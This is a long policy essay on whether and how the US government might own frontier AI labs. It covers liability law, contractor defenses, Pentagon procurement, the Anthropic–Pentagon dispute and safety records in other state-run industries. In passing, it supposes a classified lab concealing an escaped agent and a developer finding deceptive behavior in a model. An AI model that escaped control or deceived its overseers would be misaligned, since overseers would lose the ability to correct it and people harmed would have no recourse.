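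The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. American Action Forum, which opposes the plan, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the government's representatives have the same goals.

State ownership could increase the need for revenue. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive the same amount as the fund. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of less than $120 billion in autumn 2026. The fund would own many other companies too, but voters promised $1,000 would have a reason to want all of them to sell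 more.

Managers might also expect the government to rescue them, which economists call a soft budget constraint. The term comes from János Kornai's work on socialist firms, which could run up losses because the state would cover them. A developer that expects the government to save it after a disaster has less to fear from one. The bill bans the fund from bailing out failing companies, but a later Congress could bail them out with other money.

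Part ownership may also weaken the government's own checks on deployment. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who says the government can't regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them. Kalash has the same concern about investigations and liability rules. He suggests keeping public stakes passive and separate from the ministries that regulate AI, with no exemption from liability. But a passive owner couldn't block an unsafe release, and blocking such releases is much of the reason Sanders wants the government to have votes.

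The bill had "virtually no chance" of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, as Reuters columnist Mike Dolan noted in June, though the idea under discussion then was for companies to give up shares voluntarily.

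### Suing an agency lab

An agency lab would face far weaker pressure from lawsuits. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without Congress's consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many claims over injuries that federal employees cause in the course of their work (Congressional Research Service, 2025). For those claims, the government owes what a private person would owe under state law.

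The consent has limits that matter for AI. A judge hears the case without a jury, and the claimant has to prove fault because the act doesn't allow strict liability. The act doesn't allow punitive damages either, so courts couldn't adopt Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge a developer in advance for catastrophic risk. It also excludes injuries that happen abroad. If an agency's model shut down a hospital in Canada, the patients would have no claim under the act.

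The largest gap is the discretionary function exception, which protects decisions that involve policy judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress wanted to keep judges from "second-guessing" decisions based on social, economic and political policy. The exception doesn't apply when a law or rule told the employee exactly what to do. But if the employee had a choice of the kind that policy considerations could influence, the government is immune, even if the employee chose badly.

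Two Supreme Court cases show that victims' ability to sue the federal government can depend on whether officials broke a specific rule. In 1947, ships loaded with fertilizer from a government program exploded at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Court rejected the victims' claims because officials had used their judgment in planning how to make and ship the fertilizer. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a family said that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let that claim go ahead because officials had no discretion to ignore the requirement.

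Suppose an agency lab deploys a model after two weeks of testing, and the model disrupts a city's power supply. If a binding rule required eight weeks, the victims could probably get past the exception. If the rule required only as much testing as the director judged appropriate, and she weighed the danger against a military need, they probably couldn't. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its safety rules vague. Legislators could address this by writing the testing period into law.

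The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents people who sue the government, argues in *Federal Tort Claims Act* that courts have expanded the exception beyond what Congress intended. Some members of Congress want to make the government easier to sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*.

Even a successful claim may do little to make the lab more careful. The Treasury normally pays these awards from a permanent account called the Judgment Fund, so the money doesn't come out of the agency's budget. Federal law also protects individual employees from personal liability for ordinary negligence at work. For an agency lab, the part of L that comes from lawsuits could therefore be close to zero even when taxpayers owe billions.

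Military personnel, who could be among the heaviest users of a state-run model, have even fewer rights. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that they can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Congress has since opened a separate claims process for military medical malpractice, but a soldier injured on duty by a faulty AI system still couldn't sue.

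California would also have trouble bringing a case like its suit against OpenAI. The Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations unless Congress allows it. A federal court order to stop an agency from breaking federal law could still delay a model, but the people seeking the order would have to identify a law the agency had broken.

### When a contractor runs the lab

A contractor has no sovereign immunity of its own, but it can share some of the government's protection. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed into the sea and he couldn't get out through the escape hatch. His father sued the manufacturer over the hatch's design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

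- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The last condition gives a contractor a good reason to report problems. A developer that found deceptive behavior in a model would lose the defense if it concealed the behavior from the government, but might keep the defense if it reported the behavior and received precise instructions to continue. People harmed by the model could then be owed nothing, because the contractor followed an approved design and the officials who approved it were exercising discretion. It is uncertain how well the defense fits a trained model, since nobody can specify its behavior as exactly as the direction in which a hatch opens.

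The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor, a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan, had hired a man who carried out a suicide bombing there in 2016. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, accused the company of negligent supervision. The justices voted six to three to let his suit go ahead, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*. His claims concerned conduct that the military hadn't authorized and that went against its instructions. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), summarizes the rule as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for.

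If officials merely allow a private firm under soft nationalization to release a model, the firm would probably stay liable because it chose to release the model. If the military orders a model with particular safeguards removed, and their removal causes harm, the firm has a better defense.

A contractor can also ask the government to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize special terms in defense contracts. Under an executive order based on that law, agencies can promise to cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks, even beyond the money Congress has already provided. The promise normally excludes losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith among the contractor's senior managers. The law doesn't mention AI, so an agency would have to decide that a frontier model was unusually hazardous.

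Such an indemnity would do more to compensate victims than to encourage care. Suppose a contractor bears the first $100 million of any loss and the government covers the rest. A release with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would cost the contractor an expected $100,000, compared with $150 million for the private developer in the earlier example. The contractor would therefore have almost no financial reason to prevent the disaster. Victims would have a much better chance of full payment, because the government can pay more than any company.

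The contractor can still lose its management contract. In 2015 the Energy Department declined to extend the contract of the group that ran Los Alamos, a year after a waste drum packed at the lab burst in an underground repository. This resembles pressure from a business customer, except that the government is the only customer and may have few other qualified bidders.

### A public corporation that people can sue

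Government ownership doesn't always provide this protection. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that sells electricity to millions of people. In 2013 its workers were raising a fallen power line from the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker's boat hit it. He was badly injured and his passenger died.

In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected TVA's argument that it had the same immunity for discretionary decisions as a federal agency. Congress had excluded TVA from the Federal Tort Claims Act and said in a separate law that it could "sue and be sued". The Court held that TVA can be sued like a private company over its commercial work, such as supplying power. It can claim immunity for governmental work only if a suit would seriously interfere with that work.

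Whether a nationalized lab would keep its commercial pressures depends more on its legal form than on the size of the government's stake. In general, an agency would lose nearly all of them, while a company would keep them. The government owns all of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), yet TVA has paying customers and can face ordinary negligence claims. Congress could set up a frontier lab on the same terms. The lab would probably be open to lawsuits over models it sold to businesses, but it could still claim immunity for work such as helping an intelligence agency break into a foreign network.

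### Secret work and captive users

A failure damages an organization's reputation only if people hear about it. A classified lab could keep a failed test or an escaped agent secret, perhaps for good reasons, since a public report might teach an enemy how to attack the system. The victims of a break-in by such an agent might notice it but never learn who was responsible. The lab would then face no pressure from newspapers or customers over the failure.

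Secrecy also makes lawsuits harder. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss a case that can't continue without that evidence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the three dissenting justices in *Hencely* warned that such suits could require releasing classified material and questioning commanders.

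The lab would still care about its reputation among the researchers it needed to recruit, and its director would want the trust of the officials who set the budget. But those officials may hear about problems mainly from the lab itself. Under soft nationalization, the company would still be exposed to criticism for its public products but not for its classified work.

Government users also have less power than business customers. A bank can move from OpenAI to Anthropic, but a military unit has to use the system its commanders choose. Its staff can complain about outages or wrong answers, and the Pentagon has its own testers. But if the lab and its users both report to the secretary of defense, the secretary can order the users to accept the model, and soldiers in that position could not sue.

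A government lab that offered its models to the public would face more pressure if people could get a similar model elsewhere. If the government absorbed all the American developers, businesses would have to choose between the state's model and foreign or open ones.

### Annual budgets in place of investors

An agency lab earns no revenue from its models, so it loses no profit by waiting, and m in the decision rule drops to zero. It has no shareholders to demand faster growth or sell their shares after an accident. Congress funds it, usually a year at a time.

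A nationalized program would still face deadlines from the budget process. A lab that has nothing to show before its budget hearing may get less money the next year. Agencies also can't commit leftover money after a set date, which gives them a reason to hurry contracts and purchases. But when Congress misses the deadline for a new budget, it often passes a temporary one that stops agencies from starting new projects, which would delay safe and dangerous models alike.

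Long-term computing contracts would also put less pressure on a government lab. Federal agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, and most of their contracts let them cancel when it suits the government if they pay the supplier for work already done and the costs of stopping. But if the government moved Anthropic's staff into an agency, somebody would still owe the company's suppliers up to $900.9 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to take over those contracts. If the government only bought shares, the company would remain responsible for them.

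Private investors may not object to a smaller public stake. Intel's shares rose about fivefold in the months after the government bought a stake, according to Dolan, though Mint later reported a sharp fall. Intel's case is weak evidence of how investors would react to losing half of a company without payment.

### Who would still be racing?

Merging the American developers into one program would remove domestic rivals and therefore most of s, the value of the customers a developer loses by waiting to deploy. Foreign rivals would remain, and if the government kept several labs, they might compete with each other, as Los Alamos and Livermore did in designing nuclear weapons.

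Soft nationalization leaves domestic competition in place, and an order against one company can help its competitors. During the 19 days when Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5, OpenAI and Google could win its customers. A restriction on every developer would avoid this.

In a government lab, the lost pressures could partly be replaced by pressure from auditors, legislators who control the budget and commanders who want a new model before a foreign military has one. The September accord that companies signed at the White House also encourages them to use an independent external auditor and a committee that oversees their internal controls, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In a secret program, auditors and legislators could check only what they had clearance to see, and the government tells only a handful of members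 of Congress about some of its most sensitive military programs.

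## Are governments more careful operators than companies?

A government lab might take more care than a company because it would lose no sales by waiting, or less care because it would have less to fear from courts and customers. Governments have hardly any record of building frontier models, so the best evidence comes from older industries in which public and private operators do the same dangerous work.

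### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares how well public and private facilities in the United States obey two environmental laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments own about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

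The two researchers adjusted for differences in size or type of facility, past violations, earlier enforcement, the state, the year, and the income and population of the surrounding county. Public facilities still did worse:

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Difference relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| In breach of clean-air rules during the year | 1 percentage point more likely | 9% |
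| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 1 percentage point more likely | 20% |
| Unsafe water or missing treatment | 0.02 more violations per utility a year | 14% |
| Missed water tests, late reports and similar failures | 0.18 more violations per utility a year | 29% |
| Fined after a clean-air violation | 5 percentage points less likely | About 20% |

The differences are small in absolute terms. Among 50 water utilities, public ownership would mean about one extra health violation and nine extra monitoring violations (failures to test or report) a year. The relative differences are larger because most utilities commit very few violations. The study's coefficients imply that a public utility commits about 60% more health violations and over 70% more monitoring violations than an otherwise identical private one.

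The monitoring result is the most relevant to AI. A well-run utility can break a health rule because its river is dirty, but a missed test is usually the managers' fault, so Konisky and Teodoro consider monitoring violations better evidence of how ownership affects behavior. A missed water test also resembles a skipped safety evaluation more closely than an accident does.

Konisky and Teodoro give a political explanation. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to find the money elsewhere or persuade elected officials to raise charges. Penalties also deter public agencies less. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the agency. They point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

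Agencies can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost a series of administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got an exemption from Congress.

The study has limits. When the researchers included every type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, public ones still appeared to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Regulators were clearly less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals, but the differences in other penalties could be due to chance. Ownership was also not assigned at random. A public hospital may have harder work because it takes the patients whom private ones turn away, and the county figures capture only part of that.

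Most of the 4,277 public utilities belong to local governments. Only 73 of them are federal, as are 15 of the power plants. A small town may be unable to afford a new treatment plant, a problem that a national AI program with billions of dollars might not have. Konisky himself cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

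### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Public ownership may matter less than whether an owner loses money when something goes wrong. American nuclear power offers a test. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that price-regulated utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. For example, if accidents fell by three a year at the sold reactors and by two at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of one accident a year.

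She found that safety had, if anything, improved while the plants produced more electricity. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Workers also received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers put the increase in output at 10 percentage points.

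In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because shutdowns cost them more. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once it is built, so in a competitive market its owner loses a large profit every day it stands idle. A regulated utility may recover much of its costs through the prices it can charge, so it has less reason to prevent a shutdown.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a month-long shutdown costs a competitive owner $30 million and a regulated one $5 million, and that a $200,000 repair lowers the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point. The repair saves the competitive owner an expected $300,000, so that owner makes it. It saves the regulated owner an expected $50,000, which is less than the repair costs.

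Later work removed much of the evidence that competition made reactors safer. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of earlier research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. However, their results don't show that competition made reactors more dangerous.

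These studies also don't compare governments with companies, because most of the owners on both sides were private and differed in how they earned their money. The regulated utilities resemble a government lab only in that both can recover costs without winning customers. Hausman adds that nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that her explanation depends on a strong regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could avoid the cost of a shutdown by keeping a damaged reactor running.

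### Chinese coal mines

State operators had the better safety record in Chinese coal mining. In 2005, small mines run by township and village enterprises produced 36% of the country's coal but had 74% of the deaths, according to China Brief's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*. Their death rate per ton of coal was about five times that of the rest of the industry, which included the large state mines.

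China Brief blames insecure property rights for much of the difference. In 1998, Beijing decided to close small mines because the country had too much coal. Owners who expected more closures had little reason to buy safety equipment that would take many years to pay for itself. *Occupational Safety in China's Coal Mining Industry* notes that many of their workers were also farmers with no mining training.

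Mine owners also paid little when miners died. Before 2004, a dead miner's family generally received between $1,300 and $6,400. In 2005, Shanxi province raised the payment to about $25,000, but at the national death rate this was still only about 1% of a mine's gross profit. The province then added a fine of about $130,000 per death, payable to the local government. The fine gave officials an income from accidents and owners another reason to pay families to keep quiet.

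The central government also had some control over safety standards in the large state mines but virtually none over small private ones, according to a hearing record from the U.S. Congress (2005). So the comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of supervision, training and money. Many township mines were also closely tied to local governments, which makes them an imperfect example of private enterprise.

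A comparison with the United States suggests that state ownership wasn't the main reason for the safer mines. In 2005, China had 2.73 deaths per million tons of coal, and the United States had 0.04. On China Brief's figures, China's mines outside the township sector had a rate of about 1.1, more than 25 times that of the privately run American industry. Geology explains part of this gap, because two-thirds of American coal came from surface mines, which are safer than China's underground ones. But a privately run industry could clearly be much safer than China's state mines.

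The best Chinese evidence comes from mines that remained state-owned. In March 1998, the central government handed management of its key state mines to provincial governments, and in February 2001 it took back safety supervision. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) found that death rates rose with provincial control.

The working paper *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) explains this with a simple model of collusion between local officials and mine managers. A manager can choose a safe method or a more profitable one that sometimes kills people. To use the dangerous method, he has to bribe the local government. Officials gain from the bribe and from their share of the mine's taxes, but they may lose their posts if an accident comes to light. They are more willing to agree when their share of the taxes is larger, and less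 willing when the press is more active.

The data from 1995 to 2005 fit the model. Death rates were lower where more newspapers circulated. During the years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces where the official responsible for safety was a local, who could presumably make a secret deal more easily. The researchers found no support for the alternative explanation that mines had become more dangerous because they produced more coal. However, newspaper circulation is a rough measure of scrutiny, and other things changed in China during those years.

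Former officials can weaken supervision of ordinary companies as well. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang found that Chinese firms with political connections had two to three times the worker death rate of other firms. They counted a publicly traded firm as connected if one of its top executives had held a high government post. The raw rates for 2008 to 2013 were 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees in connected firms and 0.024 in the rest, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. The difference was smaller in provinces that promoted safety regulators only if they met safety targets.

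Governments can also use their power to make an industry safer. China's coal mines have become much safer since 2003, and *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) concludes that state commitment and policy were central to the speed and size of the improvement. Economic development and a changing labor market also helped.

### Regulators, shutdowns and money

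These industries give different answers about ownership, but three other conditions explain much of the pattern:

| Comparison | Who did better | Outside regulation | Cost of stopping work | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Private owners, by a small margin | Regulators fine some public violators less often | Public agencies rarely face closure | Public managers need political approval |
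| American reactors | Competitive owners did no worse and perhaps slightly better | One regulator can close any plant | Higher for competitive owners | Running plants earned large profits |
| Chinese coal mines | Large state mines | Beijing had little control over small mines | Small owners hid deaths to avoid closure | Small owners invested little |

A regulator's independence seems to matter more than who owns the operator. China's state mines had the same owner before and after 1998, yet more miners died once the officials who supervised the mines gained more from their output. A nationalized AI program could create the same problem if one department ran the lab, wanted to use its models and judged whether they were safe. Legal immunity would make this worse, because victims couldn't turn to the courts when the regulator was weak.

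A national program might also be better funded than a company, because a government could give a lab enough money to test thoroughly without the lab having to sell anything first. The public managers in Konisky and Teodoro's study had trouble getting that kind of money, but legislators may be more generous to a program they consider vital to national security than to a town's water supply.

### From running a reactor to releasing a model

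Reactors and water systems are mature technologies. Inspectors know how much of a contaminant is too much and how often a utility should test for it, and Konisky and Teodoro could count violations because these rules already existed. A frontier developer is still finding out what its model can do, and few binding rules set how long it must test or what result is good enough.

Revenue also gives reactor owners and AI developers different incentives. The owner of a running reactor has a reason to pay for repairs, because a shutdown would cut off its income. A developer with a finished model has a reason to hurry, since it earns nothing from the model until release.

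The threat of a shutdown would do little to make a company delay a release for more testing. Suppose a regulator would take a model off the market for a month after a serious incident, costing the developer $1.5 billion in sales. If another month of testing cuts the chance of an incident by 0.5 percentage points, it saves the developer an expected $7.5 million. But releasing the model a month later also costs $1.5 billion in sales. The threat can therefore justify spending on better monitoring or a quick repair, but not a long delay. A regulator that wanted longer testing would have to require it before release.

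The American nuclear weapons program is a closer parallel for the development of a new technology. It left contamination that the government was still cleaning up decades later, which shows that an operator with no shareholders can still leave a great deal of damage for others. It doesn't show that a company would have done better under the same wartime pressure, since the government set the deadlines and would have been the customer either way.

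### The Pentagon asks for speed

The Pentagon's choices as an AI customer offer more direct evidence of how a security agency weighs speed against caution. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, called for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He also created a board that could waive internal requirements not imposed by statute.

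In the memorandum, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. These terms prevent a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows.

A military can have good reasons to hurry. If an enemy has better tools, delay may lead to deaths. Some uses also carry little risk, such as a chatbot that drafts routine paperwork. But the 30-day target applies to very different uses, and it leaves less time to test a model on military tasks its developer may never have tried. A supplier that needs eight weeks to secure a model for a classified network could lose the contract to one that needs four.

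The target speeds up deployment to one customer. It doesn't directly push developers to release models to the public sooner, because the 30 days begin only at public release. The contract terms are a clearer push, since they call for developers to supply their models with fewer limits.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under a contract signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to accept any lawful use. If it refused, the Pentagon might declare the company a supply-chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry.

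Amodei refused the day before the deadline, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He said surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI, because the government can legally buy scattered data about people's movements and browsing, which a model could combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

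The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. It objected that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military acts within the law. That is a serious argument, because few people would want a company's executives to decide during a conflict which lawful operations could go ahead. But it depends on the law already forbidding the uses people fear most, and Amodei used the example of purchased data to argue that the law does not forbid them.

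President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to replace them, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said protected similar limits. The government had another supplier almost at once, so Anthropic's refusal was less of an obstacle to military use of AI.

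Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On March 26, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully, and Anthropic's prospectus still listed the dispute as a risk.

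Anthropic could refuse a powerful customer and keep growing because it had many others. Some of them hesitated, according to Anthropic's court filings, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would continue to offer Claude for work unrelated to defense. Claude still rose in Apple's app chart and in Ramp's records, though Claude Code probably explains more of the business growth than the dispute does.

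### A customer is not an owner

The dispute is weak evidence about when a state-owned lab would release its models. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over permitted uses, and neither proposed longer testing. The Pentagon was also a buyer that wanted a tool for its own work, whereas a state owner would have to build the model, pay for the testing and answer to Congress if the model escaped during a test.

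The owner might be a civilian agency rather than the Pentagon. The Energy Department, for example, owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. An AI lab under a similar department could have a director willing to tell the military to wait, especially if the law gave that director a fixed term and control over testing.

But government ownership would remove a lab's ability to refuse as Anthropic did. The company could turn down the Pentagon's terms because it had its own board and other customers. If the Pentagon had owned the lab, Hegseth could have ordered its director to remove the two limits and replaced any director who refused. Researchers who objected could have resigned, but the Pentagon would have kept the model.

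## Would losing these pressures slow or speed deployment?

Applying the decision rule to a government shows how losing commercial pressures could change a release date. The figures below are invented because nobody knows the true ones.

### The rule without profit

As before, a month of testing cuts the chance of a serious incident by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose a government lab earns nothing from its models, so m is zero. Suppose also that an incident would cost the program $10 billion through damaged government systems and lost funding. The month of testing then reduces the program's expected losses by $50 million.

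With no foreign rival, the program loses nothing by waiting, so it waits. If officials value a month's lead over a foreign rival at $1 billion, s is $1 billion and the program releases. It would release at any s above $50 million.

| Invented example | What a month of testing is worth | What waiting costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $50 billion at stake | $250 million | $600 million | Release |
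| Government with no foreign rival | $50 million | Nothing | Wait |
| Government that values a month's lead at $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion | Release |
| Same government, if it counts all $500 billion of harm to society | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | Wait |
| Same again, but a month's lead is worth $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | Release |

A program with no rival could also wait too long. In the earlier example, a third month of testing cut the chance of an incident by only 0.15 percentage points, too little to justify the delay for society. But that month is worth $15 million to the program and costs it nothing, so it would hold the model back until further testing no longer reduced the risk. Real officials would gain something from a release, such as good news before a budget hearing, but probably much less than a company that earns money every time someone uses the model.

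### How close is the foreign rival?

The value of a month's lead depends heavily on how far behind the rival is. Suppose losing the lead would cost the country $20 billion. If the rival is two months behind, a month's delay might raise the chance of losing the lead by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of $1 billion, which is the figure in the table. If the rival is a year behind, the delay might add only 0.2 points, or $40 million, and the program would wait. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind falls between these cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the program would wait.

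Nationalization could also change the size of the gap. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organization Forethought describes as a rough note, considers merging the leading Western developers into one project. Pooling their computing power could speed up their research, but it might also make the race less intense, because a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later.

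Suppose the United States is six months ahead and merging its developers lets it work 25% faster. After a year it has done 15 months' work, and its lead has grown to nine months. But China might merge its developers too. If both countries work 25% faster, China needs less than five months to reach the point where the United States is now, so the United States would have less time to stop and test than before the mergers.

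Forethought gives other reasons why the merged project might not pull ahead. The project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams might mean fewer new ideas. China might try harder to steal its models, or even blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Forethought calls the overall effect on the race unclear, though its best guess is that the race would intensify. It also warns that a government that merged its labs to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. In the rule, that would raise s even if China were no closer.

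The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), that other powers would have a stronger reason to build their own systems if America ran a new Manhattan Project than if they could buy shares in an American company. The shares would give them some of the profits and some say in what the company sold. He expects share ownership to reduce the urgency or scale of some rival projects, but not to make America's rivals give them up.

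Opponents of nationalization therefore fear that it would turn a race between firms into a race between states, which can use sabotage and force. But American firms already compete with Chinese ones, and two governments can sign a treaty to wait, while American companies that made the same agreement would risk an antitrust suit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, during the Cold War. If both sides trusted a treaty to wait, s would fall to zero and the program in the example would wait. That trust would be hard to establish because satellites, which could count missile silos, can't show what a data center is training.

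### Taking the labs out of the market

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives turned both labs into large corporations that protect their investors. They point out that the founders of both companies had feared what unrestrained corporate development of AI would do, and had promised to develop it in humanity's interest.

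One proposal for state ownership would turn the research side of OpenAI and Anthropic into something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, while public utilities would run the data centers. Companies now repeat one another's training runs at ever larger scale, partly to impress investors. A public lab could instead limit its training according to the costs and benefits to the public. State ownership would remove the pressure from investors and much of the need for revenue.

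Schneier and Sanders explain why changing the owner would change the pace, but their plan might slow the two companies they would nationalize without slowing the industry as a whole. Google, Meta and xAI would go on competing. Schneier and Sanders also want to cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels, and accept that some researchers would leave for any private labs that could still pay more.

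They mention that Chinese developers are only a few months behind, but treat this as a reason OpenAI and Anthropic may never be profitable. Under the decision rule, a close foreign rival also means a government loses more by waiting. They also want public models to be open. If that means anyone can download them, the labs might train fewer models but release them to more people.

Limited funding could slow a public lab, whatever its officials thought about safety. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development. Anthropic alone owes its suppliers $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, more than a third of that amount.

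Their proposal also applies only if the companies fail in the market. They made it in August, when technology shares were falling, but in November investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had planned to ask.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would confiscate AI without waiting for a market failure or paying its owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the people must win control of it as a matter of sovereignty. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February to get fewer limits on Claude. A government can therefore use the law to speed deployment as well as to slow it.

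Ackerman also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would have regulators block a model's release only if its expected harm exceeded certain levels, such as 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage. A public owner could apply a stricter or looser standard, and we can't predict which from public ownership alone.

The pace of deployment could also depend on whether the government paid for the companies. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a seizure without payment would face a serious challenge in court. If the government bought Anthropic for $1.3 trillion, roughly its stock market value soon after listing, and borrowed the money at 4%, it would owe $52 billion a year in interest, compared with the company's annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter. Officials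 who had to justify that expense would want the company to keep selling new models.

### One project instead of several

A merged project would have no American competitor to take its customers, so it would lose less by waiting, even if it still sold its models for profit. The argument for merging the labs therefore doesn't depend on officials having better motives than executives.

A merger also leaves fewer developers who could make a disastrous mistake. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that at least one does is about 3.9% a year, so a single project would be safer if its own annual risk were below that.

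A single project's risk could rise, though, if nobody outside it could find its mistakes. Forethought points out that competitors have a reason to examine one another's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible. In June 2026, for example, Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A single project would have fewer outside experts like these. Forethought also thinks that regulation could calm the race between companies without a merger, and that teams inside a single project might still race each other.

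### When slower is the objection

Some opponents reject nationalization because they expect it to slow AI down. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would replace experiments by many firms with reviews, licenses and compliance rules, and that America would lose ground to its foreign rivals. He would probably agree with Schneier and Sanders that a nationalized lab would train fewer models, but they disagree about whether that would be a loss.

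Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn took it over in the late 1970s and concluded that it protected the existing airlines so thoroughly that the best remedy was to abolish it. This shows how regulation can hold back an industry, but the board didn't run an airline. An agency that wants a model for its own work has a reason to hurry its reviews, and the Pentagon already has a board that can waive internal requirements.

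Thierer's R Street Institute article also reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to prevent the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with a stake in an AI developer might likewise resist withdrawing a dangerous model if many voters or agencies relied on it.

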